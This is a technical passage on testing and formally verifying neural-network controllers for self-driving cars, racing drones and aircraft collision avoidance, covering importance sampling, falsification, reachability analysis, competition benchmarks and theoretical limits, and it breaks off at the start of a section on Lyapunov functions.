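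Test miles are also weaker evidence about conditions the tests did not cover. For example, a million miles in dry daylight are weak evidence about how safely a car drives on icy roads at night. In an online discussion of the RAND report, one engineer read from its graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that the cars would have to drive them "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers.

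The trials also have to be independent. If ten flights all use the same badly shielded camera cable, they are closer to one trial of the cable than to ten.

### Simulation makes the numbers feasible

If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, a company with 1,000 computers can simulate 3 billion hours of operation in 125 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that developers could speed up testing this much, because real-time software usually needs all the capacity of its computer and someone has to check whether each output is correct. A network with 10,000 weights is easier to test quickly, since an ordinary workstation can run many copies of it and a program can check each run against the specification.

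Confidence gained from simulated trials applies only to the simulator. MAVLab's 600 simulated runs give a confidence interval of about 92 to 96 per cent for its networks' success rate, well above the 78 per cent they achieved on the real track. More simulated runs would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the real-track result.

Large numbers of runs are also expensive when each one includes detailed traffic or camera images. With plain random sampling, usually called Monte Carlo, the relative error of an estimated failure probability is about

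1/√(np),

so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ, that means 10ʳ⁺² runs, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) puts it. At one failure in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs, and almost all of them are uneventful.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of an encounter x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with the weight

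W(x) = P(x)/q(x),

and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that this can greatly reduce the variance if q puts a high probability on the regions where failures occur.

For example, suppose that another car cuts in dangerously close in one encounter out of 10,000, that the tested car crashes in a tenth of these cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its crash probability is one in 100,000. Plain sampling needs 10 million runs to measure this to within 10 per cent. If the tester makes half of all simulated encounters dangerous, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 dangerous encounters and 100 crashes, so the estimate is

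100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001,

which is the right answer, with about the same relative error, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

The correction works only if the test produces every kind of encounter that leads to a crash, and does so often enough for each to appear in the runs. Suppose the car has a second weakness that also causes one crash in 100,000 encounters, but the altered traffic produces these crashes only once in 10 million. The 2,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of them. The estimate will then be half the true value, but its calculated error will still be 10 per cent. If one did occur, its weight of 100 would exceed the combined weight of all the other crashes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

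Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. For example, the tester first estimates how often another vehicle comes within ten metres, then how often those encounters come within five metres, and continues until the final stage, a collision. The failure probability is the product of the stage probabilities, so six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the error is about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need almost 20 million runs to match that. The real reduction in runs is smaller because the method generates each new encounter by slightly changing an earlier one, so the runs are not independent. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but see the number of variables needed to describe a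 scenario as a key limitation.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

In the cut-in example, the tester knew which encounters were dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to find them. In their simulation, the surrounding cars mostly follow a model of human driving built from recordings of real traffic. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one selected car makes an adversarial move, such as cutting in or braking. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios P/q over all its steps, which corrects for every departure from normal traffic.

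Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible. Feng and colleagues removed those moments. In a preliminary experiment that trained a network only to cause crashes, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network started to learn. When training the testing traffic itself, they penalised each crash, with larger penalties for crashes with larger weights. Training therefore favoured traffic in which no single crash would dominate the estimate.

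The basic experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The tested driving model crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 310 drives in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives with plain simulation and an average of 91,000 with the new method, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout and about 940-fold for 25-kilometre drives.

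The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual, and a computer synchronised their movements with the car's. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues calculate that testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, which makes their method over 100,000 times faster.

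The reweighted crash rates agreed with plain simulation, although the 234 million plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, too few to check each type of crash closely. Another version of the training, in which the network learned from traffic it generated itself, increased the number of crashes but underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues discovered this by comparing the results with plain simulation, which a company that adopts the method to avoid running 190 million drives will not have.

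Both the plain and the accelerated estimates depend on the model of human driving. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model predicts, the estimated rate of crashes due to cut-ins will be about a third of the true rate, however many runs the tester makes. The simulated environment includes moving vehicles and road layouts but leaves out factors such as weather. It would not have revealed Waymo's failures with school buses, floods or construction zones. The track tests did not check whether the car could detect real vehicles, because there were none on the track.

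### Searching for a failure

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for individual failures, from probability estimation, which describes how often failures happen. A developer who wants to repair a controller may not need the failure rate, because a single failure is enough to start with.

Falsification starts by turning the specification into a score that is negative when a run violates it. The cart that halves its distance to a mark at every step again provides an example. It starts within 1 metre of the mark and must get within 0.1 metres in four steps without ever straying more than 2 metres away. Suppose that a disturbance of up to 3 centimetres now pushes it at each step:

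x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.03.

The score for reaching the mark is 0.1 minus the cart's smallest distance from it during the run. The score for staying close is 2 minus its largest distance. The overall score is the lower of the two, so it is negative if the cart breaks either requirement.

Next, the developer chooses what the search may vary, in this case the starting position and the four disturbances. An optimiser runs the simulation, computes the score, changes these five numbers and keeps changes that lower the score. Without disturbances, a cart that starts at 1 metre ends 0.0625 metres from its target and scores 0.0375. As the search pushes every disturbance towards +0.03, the final distance grows to 0.119 metres and the score falls to −0.019, which is a counterexample. A search that follows the score can find a violation in a few dozen runs, whereas uniformly random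 choices of the five numbers would produce one about once in 700 runs.

Finally, the developer replays the worst case, preferably in a more detailed simulator or on the real machine, and looks for the step where the controller went wrong.

The choice of score can cause a search to miss failures. If the score is a car's distance to the nearest vehicle, the optimiser may spend the whole search refining near misses on a highway and never find a collision that occurs at a junction. Restarting from many different encounters helps but does not guarantee that one of them is near the failure.

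A search may also find failures that nobody needs to worry about. When Feng and colleagues trained a network to make the eight nearest cars cause crashes, three of the cars in one run together boxed in the tested car until it crashed. Human drivers seldom coordinate like this, and a car with nowhere to go may crash even with a perfect controller.

#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most probable failure instead of the most extreme one. It treats the disturbances as the moves of an opponent and usually trains that opponent by reinforcement learning. Among all sequences of disturbances that make the system fail, it tries to maximise

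log P(w(0)) + log P(w(1)) + … + log P(w(T−1)),

where P is the probability of each disturbance in normal operation. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from one, so the opponent can tell whether it is getting closer.

If the cart starts at 1 metre and the disturbances follow a bell curve, with small ones more common than large ones, the most likely failure involves pushes of about 0.4, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8 centimetres. The last push is the largest because the controller has no time left to correct it. The developer learns more from this failure than from the extreme case, in which every push is as large as possible.

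*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports what it describes as the first application of importance sampling to a commercial self-driving truck system, after earlier demonstrations in automated driving on simpler academic models. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative network learns to produce disturbances that lead to failure. The disturbances included errors in the perceived positions of other road users. Both methods found failures in simulation where Monte Carlo testing found none. The researchers then identified the errors that the failures had in common using principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Such patterns are more useful to an engineer than a list of separate crashes, but their relevance to the real truck depends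 on how closely the simulated sensor errors resemble real ones.

### Finding failures of controllers that use cameras

Searching is harder when the controller's input is an image. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and most combinations of them do not look like anything a camera could see. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) searched over the machine's state instead and used a simulator to produce the image for each state.

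Chakraborty and Bansal's main example is a small aircraft that taxies along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. They chose 101 values for each, rendered an image for each of the million or so combinations and recorded the controller's command.

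They then worked backwards from the unsafe states. Let l(x) be the distance from the aircraft to the unsafe region, negative inside it. In discrete steps, the worst score along the path from x is

V(x) = min( l(x), V(x′) ),

where x′ is the state that follows x. This is the same kind of score that falsification uses, but the calculation produces it for every starting state at once. The states with V(x) of zero or less are those from which the controller will steer the aircraft off the runway. Paths share states, so the simulator does not have to render the same images again and again. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating every starting state separately would have taken 67.5 days.

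The analysis found a failure that a designer might not have thought of. From some positions, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From other positions, the controller failed only at night, because the real centreline was not visible.

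Chakraborty and Bansal also repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of the aircraft's position and heading, which let them separate failures caused by vision errors from failures that no camera could have prevented. Road crash records rarely allow this separation.

The advantage over random testing is smaller than it appears from the computing times. Random simulations produced the marking failure once in 145 runs on average, which takes less than 15 minutes at about six seconds per run. A tester who wants only one crash could therefore rely on random testing. The backward calculation is more useful for showing where failures cluster, so that an engineer can recognise a common cause.

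The grid method is also hard to extend to more complicated machines. In the second example, it found that a wheeled robot navigating offices hit table corners and chair legs and tried to squeeze through gaps that were too narrow. The robot's state has five numbers, and even with only 51 or 21 values for each, the grid had 24 million points. A drone's state has at least 12 numbers, far too many for such a grid. The method also does not check states between the grid points, so it can miss failures there and does not prove that the remaining states are safe.

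Failures of this kind are not confined to simulators. Researchers have published physical demonstrations in which altered road markings misled lane-keeping systems.

### What a search can settle

A counterexample reproduced in simulation proves that the simulated system violates its specification. The quality of the search that found it does not matter, because anyone can repeat the run. The real machine may not fail in the same way, but a track test can often show whether it does.

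A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. The rule of 3/p does not apply to it, because an optimiser does not choose its runs at random from normal operating conditions. Ten thousand runs that all explore one kind of encounter show little about other kinds. Developers can test the search by planting a known fault in the controller and checking whether the search finds it, but this only covers faults they have already thought of.

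A search is still often the easiest way to start. Testers could easily turn the requirement that a Waymo car remain stopped for a school bus into a score, such as the distance the car moves while the bus's stop arm is out. A search over simulated stops with different bus positions and surrounding traffic might have exposed the faulty release before it reached the road. If the search had found nothing, Waymo would still not have known whether the release was safe around school buses.

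## Proofs that follow every reachable state

Testing and falsification run the closed loop from one starting state at a time, so they can always miss a failure that begins from an untried state. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the machine could be in. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no run of the model from those starting states can fail within the time examined.

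### Forward from the starting set

In a reach-avoid specification of the kind that Akinwande and colleagues use, call the starting set I, the goal set G, the avoid set A and the number of steps T. Let next(X) be the set of all states that can follow a state in X under some allowed disturbance. The reachable sets are then

R(0) = I, R(t+1) = next(R(t)).

The closed loop is safe for T steps if none of the sets R(0), …, R(T) overlaps A. It reaches the goal if one of them lies entirely inside G.

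In practice a program computes an over-approximation R̂(t) of the reachable set R(t). The program may therefore fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, but any safety proof it finds is valid. A proof that the controller reaches the goal G is also valid, because if R̂(t) fits inside G, so does R(t). Much of the research in this field tries to make R̂(t) smaller without making it too slow to compute.

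### Three ways to bound one step

The cart from the earlier examples moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and its network sets u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which halves the distance to the mark at every step. Suppose the cart starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and must be within 1.2 metres of the mark one step later. Its next position is always between −0.5 and 0.5, so it meets the requirement. Whether a program can prove this depends on how it tracks x and u.

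Plain interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. Both ReLU units output values between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the range of x gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide to prove the limit of 1.2 because interval arithmetic ignores how u depends on x. Reaching 1.5 would require both x = 1 and u = 0.5, but at x = 1 the network's command is −0.5.

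Linear bounds keep that link. If the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number m, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m·(z − l)/(m − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. For both of the cart's units l is −1 and m is 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. To bound u from above, the program uses the lower line for the first unit, whose weight is negative, and the upper line for the second:

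u ≤ −0.5·αx + 0.5·(−0.5x + 0.5) = −(0.25 + 0.5α)·x + 0.25.

With α = 0.5, this bound is u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25. Because it still contains x, adding x to both sides cancels half of the added x and gives x + u ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, so the next position is at most 0.75. By symmetry it is at least −0.75, which proves that it stays within the limit of 1.2.

Other slopes also give correct bounds, though some are tighter than others. For the cart, the upper bound is 1 − 0.5α, so α = 0 gives 1 and α = 1 gives the exact answer, 0.5. A program can therefore adjust the slopes freely to look for a better bound. The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

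The third way is to split the starting set at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero, so the next position is exactly 0.5x and lies between 0 and 0.5. The left half is the mirror image, so the two halves together give the exact range [−0.5, 0.5], whatever the slope. Splitting helps plain intervals less. They give [−0.5, 1] for the right half and [−1, 0.5] for the left. The combined range, [−1, 1], is enough to prove the limit of 1.2 but is twice as wide as the exact range.

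Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN applies the same steps to large networks. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear function with a line above or below it, until it has a bound of the form

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

for the quantity F that has to stay positive. The smallest value of the right-hand side over a box of states takes one line of arithmetic. A pass through the network costs about as much as computing one gradient in training.

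The verifier first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none and a single pass is inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. One rule is to cut along the input i for which |aᵢ| times the box's width along i is largest, because that input contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out with some pieces undecided, the result is "unknown".

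### How the error builds up

A bound that is good enough for one step may be useless after several. If a program restarts plain interval arithmetic from the new range at every step, the cart's computed range grows from 1 metre either side of the mark to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 metres, while the true range shrinks to 0.0625 metres. The earlier specification required the cart to come within 0.1 metres of the mark in four steps and always stay within 2 metres, so the proof fails at the second step. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 shrink the range by a quarter at each step, to 0.32 metres after four. This proves that the cart stays within 2 metres, but not that it comes within 0.1 metres.

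With two or more state variables, the shape of the set causes a further loss of precision. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the program describes every set by a box with sides parallel to the axes. Starting from a square, each rotation requires a new box √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and covers 256 times the area.

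This is the wrapping effect. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that it undermines the obvious way to build a closed-loop verifier, which is to pass ranges back and forth between a tool for networks and a tool for plants. Even when each tool's ranges are tight by themselves, the combined ranges are loose after a few control steps.

#### Shapes that remember

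Better tools use descriptions that record how the state variables depend on each other. A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors g₁, …, gₖ, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1:

{ c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }.

Rotating a zonotope means rotating c and each of the vectors, so the result in the example above is exact. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the βᵢ, which lets them describe curved sets.

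A Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For the cart after one step, a perfect Taylor model would be 0.5x(0) + [0, 0]. Because the formula still contains x(0), terms can still cancel in later steps, and wrapping affects only the error interval.

Akinwande and colleagues use polyhedral enclosures. For each nonlinear term of the plant, they divide the region of states into triangles (or the equivalent in higher dimensions), choose a value above and a value below the term at each corner, and take the solid between the upper and lower values. They write these solids and the network as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, such as those that indicate whether a ReLU unit is on or off. Solving it for the smallest and largest value of each state variable gives the next box. Their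 program can also combine several steps into one problem, which preserves the links between the steps but takes longer to solve.

#### Bounds from complete runs

Zhang and colleagues avoid computing sets between the steps at all. Their tool, DeepNNC, runs the closed loop from chosen starting states to the time of interest and relies on a Lipschitz constant K: two runs that start a distance d apart end at most K·d apart. In one dimension, if runs from a and b end at φ(a) and φ(b), no run that starts between them can end below

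(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2.

The tool adds runs where this bound is lowest until the bound is close to the lowest value found so far. On the problems Zhang and colleagues tried, it was on average 37 to 768 times faster than three earlier tools.

The quality of the result depends on K. The cart's true constant over four steps is 0.0625, and with that value, two runs from −1 and 1 give the exact range. But a cautious engineer might add the plant's factor of 1 to the network's factor of 0.5, which gives 1.5 per step and 5.1 over four steps. The bound is then exactly as loose as the one from plain intervals. Zhang and colleagues estimate K separately for different parts of the starting set. This speeds up the search, but the bound holds only if none of the estimates is too low.

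### Backward from the goal and the danger

A proof can also work backward from the goal, which here is to be within 0.1 metres of the mark. Without disturbances, a cart within 0.2 metres of the mark reaches the goal in one step. A cart within 0.4 metres needs two steps, within 0.8 metres three, and within 1.6 metres four. The last range includes every starting position within 1 metre, which proves that the cart reaches the goal from any of them in four steps.

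Disturbances make the backward calculation more delicate. If a push of up to 3 centimetres acts at every step, a cart at 0.2 metres lands somewhere between 0.07 and 0.13 metres and may or may not reach the goal. There are therefore two backward sets:

Must(X) = states from which every disturbance leads into X,

May(X) = states from which at least one disturbance leads into X.

For the goal of 0.1 metres, the must-set contains positions up to 0.14 metres and the may-set contains positions up to 0.26 metres. Proving that the cart reaches the goal requires the must-set, and any approximation of it has to be too small, because the cart could miss the goal from a single wrongly included state. To prove that the cart avoids danger, we need the may-set of the avoid set, and that approximation has to be too large. Researchers have studied forward analysis more, partly because it never needs a set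 that is too small.

The other reason is that networks cannot be inverted. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so many different inputs lead to the same output. Akinwande and colleagues therefore search for the smallest and largest values of each state variable from which the next state can lie in the target. They first search the whole operating range, where their bounds are loose, and then repeat the search inside the box these values define. In a rigid-body attitude control problem with six state variables, repeating the search shrank the box about 200-fold. The final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the one an earlier tool produced, and it took less computing time to find.

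For the inner approximations, which must lie within the true sets, the method samples states from the outer box and keeps those that land in the target. It then fits a box among these states and confirms with a forward calculation that every state in the box leads into the target.

Their strategy, FaBRIC, combines forward and backward analysis. It computes forward sets from the starting set for most of the steps (at least three quarters in the experiments) and backward sets from the goal and avoid sets for the rest. The goal part is proved when the last forward set lies inside the goal's inner backward set. The avoid part is proved when every forward set misses the avoid set and the last one also misses all of the avoid set's outer backward sets.

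The table compares FaBRIC with forward analysis alone. Each range covers three networks, one with half as many units as in the standard test problem, one with the same number and one with twice as many.

| Problem | Steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal part | FaBRIC, avoid part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Simplified car | 50 | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s | 260–409 s |
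| Attitude control | 10 | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

For the car, FaBRIC checked a single property up to 7.6 times faster than a forward run. But one forward run checks both properties, while FaBRIC needs a run for each. Counting both runs, FaBRIC was between 2.2 and 3.7 times faster on the car, about half as fast on attitude control and about eight times slower on the small cart problem, which takes only seconds with either method. Working backward is useful for some problems, but nobody yet has a reliable rule for choosing the number of backward steps, which Akinwande and colleagues leave to future work.

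### What the tools can prove in 2026

The best public record of progress is a yearly friendly competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for plants with neural network controllers. Four tools took part, and the organisers ran them on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

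The 12 problems use networks with at most a thousand units and at most five hidden layers. The table shows how long each of three tools took to prove the required property for a selection of these problems.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
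| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |

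The tools also found real violations. An aeroplane controller with 12 state variables broke its limits within seven control steps when every variable started at its highest value. CORA first runs random simulations. If one shows a violation, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds, because rounding and integration errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong.

No tool has solved the docking problem, although its plant is simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance between two spacecraft, which makes the boundary of the avoid set curved. Another problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart, was hard because the controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, after every range in the starting set was cut to 40 per cent of its original width.

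The two robot controllers have the same number of units. The researchers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, they represented uncertainty about the state as a set and updated the weights for the whole set at once. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Planning for verification before training can therefore save far more time than waiting for a faster tool.

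Progress between competitions has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools tested on the same 12 problems as the year before. The four returning tools proved, refuted and failed on essentially the same cases. The clearest improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, which took 14 minutes instead of 40 for one proof about a double pendulum.

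#### Two driving problems

In the cruise-control problem, a car travels at about 30 metres per second behind another at about 32, with a gap of between 79 and 100 metres. The car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds the gap must stay above

10 + 1.4·v,

where v is the speed of the following car. All four tools proved this in a few seconds or less. The proof covers one braking manoeuvre, on a straight road, with exact measurements of both cars. It does not cover harder braking or a third car that cuts in, and each of these would need a new disturbance set and a new proof.

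In the other, a simplified car has ten seconds to drive to a small goal region and must arrive almost stopped, with the right heading. It starts about ten units from the goal, and its starting position may vary by only 0.05 in each direction. Simulated cars reach the goal only at the last moment, so the computed sets have almost no room for error, and JuliaReach had to split the starting set into 21 pieces.

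#### The time between commands

immrax treats the network as if it updated its command continuously, whereas the competition's controllers hold each command until the next control step. For a single pendulum this changed the result. The other three tools proved that the pendulum enters the safe range within half a second and stays there for the next half second. In immrax's version, a pendulum that started at the corner of the starting set arrived too late. Both results can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. A developer who proves a controller safe at 20 commands a second has proved nothing about the same network at 200.

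### From the test quadcopter to MonoRace

The competition's quadcopter benchmark makes verifying a drone-racing network seem close. Its network has three layers of 64 units, like the one that beat the human champions in Abu Dhabi. The network must take the drone to a height of about 1 metre, with a tolerance of 6 centimetres, and hold it there. The drone's starting position may vary by 0.4 metres in each direction and its velocity by 0.4 metres per second. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the network succeeds from every allowed start. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only with starting ranges one hundredth as wide, which in six dimensions is a trillionth of the volume.

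The network is therefore not the main obstacle to a proof about MonoRace. Several other things are.

The first is the number of decisions. The test quadcopter receives 50 commands in five seconds. MonoRace sends 500 a second, or about 8,300 during its winning semi-final. If each step enlarged the computed set by 0.1 per cent more than the feedback shrank it, the set would be 5 per cent wider after 50 steps and about 4,000 times wider after 8,300. Shorter steps usually produce smaller errors, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the pole-balancing problem suggests that frequent commands cause trouble.

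The test also has a much easier starting set. The quadcopter begins perfectly level and not rotating, and only has to hover. A racing drone arrives at every gate tilted and turning, at a speed where the equations are far from linear. Its model would need state variables for the four motor speeds, as well as air drag, which the test model leaves out. It would also need a disturbance set wide enough to cover the 30 per cent errors that the team measured on its fastest lap.

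Gates also complicate the proof, because MonoRace's network receives positions relative to the next gate and its inputs jump when the drone passes one. If a computed set of states straddles a gate, the drone has passed it in some states but not in others, and the program has to follow both groups. The proof would also have to cover the sensors and the state estimator to rule out crashes like those that began with the accelerometer.

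Engineers could shorten the proof by handling one gate at a time. They would choose a set of states around each gate and show that every state in it leads safely into the set around the next. Two laps have 22 gates, so each proof would cover about three quarters of a second, or some 380 commands. That is still several times longer than the competition's quadcopter proof, but it would no longer grow with the length of the race. Each set would have to be large enough to contain the states real drones reach, and small enough that the network steers the drone from every state in it into the next set. Nobody can tell in advance whether such sets exist for a network that flies as close to the limit as M16.

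### Collision avoidance, cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, used a simpler method that works with any network verifier. The method divides the state space into small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds every command the network could give in it. The method then assumes the network might give any of those commands anywhere in the cell and marks every cell the machine could reach next.

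The first test of the method was a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The test used 341,523 cells. One verifier, ReluVal, found the possible commands in 73 seconds, and another, Reluplex, took 16 hours. Testing 100 random points in every cell instead took almost three minutes and missed one command in one cell. That is a very good result for sampling, but it is not a proof, because the missed command could have been the one that keeps the car from getting out.

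The proof showed that the car gets out from every position and speed, even when a disturbance could add or subtract up to a quarter of the engine's full force. Simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the engine suggested that the car can cope with almost half, so the gap comes from the proof's over-approximation. Random disturbances had no effect in simulation at any level, since they largely cancel out. Testing with those alone would not have revealed that a persistent headwind could trap the car.

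#### A vertical warning system

The larger example is a simplified collision-avoidance system, based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Every second, the system chooses one of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It uses one of nine networks, depending on which advice it gave last, and each network has five layers of 20 units. The intruder aircraft flies level. The system fails if the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when their horizontal separation reaches zero.

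The analysis used 3.65 million cells and 32.8 million Reluplex queries, and the queries took 175 hours of processor time. It proved that no failure can occur when the aircraft start 40 seconds from meeting, at any relative altitude up to 3,000 feet and any climb or descent rate up to 2,500 feet per minute.

The proof assumes that the pilot responds at once and, for most advice, accelerates at between a quarter and a third of the strength of gravity. It failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to half the strength of gravity, and also when they allowed the pilot to respond up to three seconds late. In a case of late response they describe, an aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system tells the pilot to descend. The pilot reacts late, keeps climbing and ends up above the intruder, so the system now advises a climb. By then the pilot has begun to follow the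 old advice and is descending. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet.

They then added a rule that forbids the system from reversing its advice more than once, and the proof succeeded despite the delay, without any change to the networks. An engineer who had only the list of failed test encounters might have tried to retrain the networks instead.

By contrast, Bak and Tran's backward search of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns, found collisions even with an aircraft that obeys instantly. Collision-avoidance networks of similar origin can therefore be provably safe or demonstrably unsafe, and a developer cannot tell which without analysing the closed loop.

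The result of verification depends on the requirement as much as on the network. The 2026 competition included networks of the same design as Julian and Kochenderfer's, and the tools found violations when the aircraft was descending quickly. This is consistent with the earlier proof because the requirements differ. The competition's version forbids the aircraft from coming within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude even while the two are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, but the original allows this.

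### A proof tested on a real car

These proofs all concern simulated machines. In 2020, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues compared proofs with the behaviour of a real one-tenth-scale autonomous racing car. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms to train a dozen networks that turned lidar distance measurements directly into steering commands, then tried to prove that the car would not hit a wall. The tools of the time could handle about 40 lidar beams, while a typical scan has 1,081.

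Networks that had passed verification also tended to drive safely in real surroundings similar to the modelled ones, which supports using verification to predict real behaviour within the modelled conditions. But the real lidar sometimes returned faulty measurements that the model did not include, so the proofs did not cover how the networks would respond to them.

### Limits that no tool can remove

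Progress on larger problems is slow partly because deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete, as both Sasaki and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues note. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

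The cart example shows why. There, splitting at zero determined which of the controller's units was on. A network with 192 units has up to 2¹⁹² combinations of on and off, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and 50 control steps involve 50 copies of the network. Dividing the state space into cells doesn't solve the problem either, because a drone has too many state variables for a grid.

These are worst cases. CORA's proof for the quadcopter took half a minute because feedback keeps nearby states close together and CORA's bounds were tight enough to avoid nearly all the combinations. NP-completeness means that someone can always construct a controller that is hard to verify, but a particular controller may not be.

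The second result is that, with exact arithmetic, no general method can decide whether a closed loop ever enters the avoid set. Every proof in this section covers only a fixed number of steps, and a controller that is safe for five seconds may fail in the sixth. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a network of fixed size that receives its own output as input can, with exact arithmetic, simulate any computer program. A closed loop has this form, so a general method for proving or ruling out permanent safety would also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Many individual controllers can still be proved permanently safe, but the proof needs some argument other than following the states step by step.

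## Proofs by certificate: stability and permanent safety

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property for all future time by induction. A program checks that, from every state in a given region, one step of the closed loop never changes the function's value in the wrong direction and never takes the state out of the region. If the check passes, it also covers every later step, because the state is still in the region, so the property holds for a mission of any length.

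### Lyapunov functions

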